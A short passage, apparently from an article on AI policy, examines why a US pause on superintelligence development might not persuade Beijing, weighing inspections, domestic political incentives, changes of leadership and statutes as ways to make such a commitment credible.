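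Ordinary signals of peaceful intent may not be convincing if superintelligence would bring overwhelming power. An aggressive government could make large sacrifices now, wait until it had that power, and then break its word. Beijing might suspect that an American pause hid a secret project. Inspections of data centres would be more convincing than the pause itself.

Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Public promises usually gain credibility because leaders who break them risk embarrassment at home. A president who ended a pause early because China was catching up would probably face little embarrassment and might win votes.

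The other difficulty is that a government's intentions can change when the people in it change. Even Chinese leaders who trusted the current president would have reason to doubt the next one. A statute would reassure them more, but Congress would have to hold American companies back before China had done anything in return.
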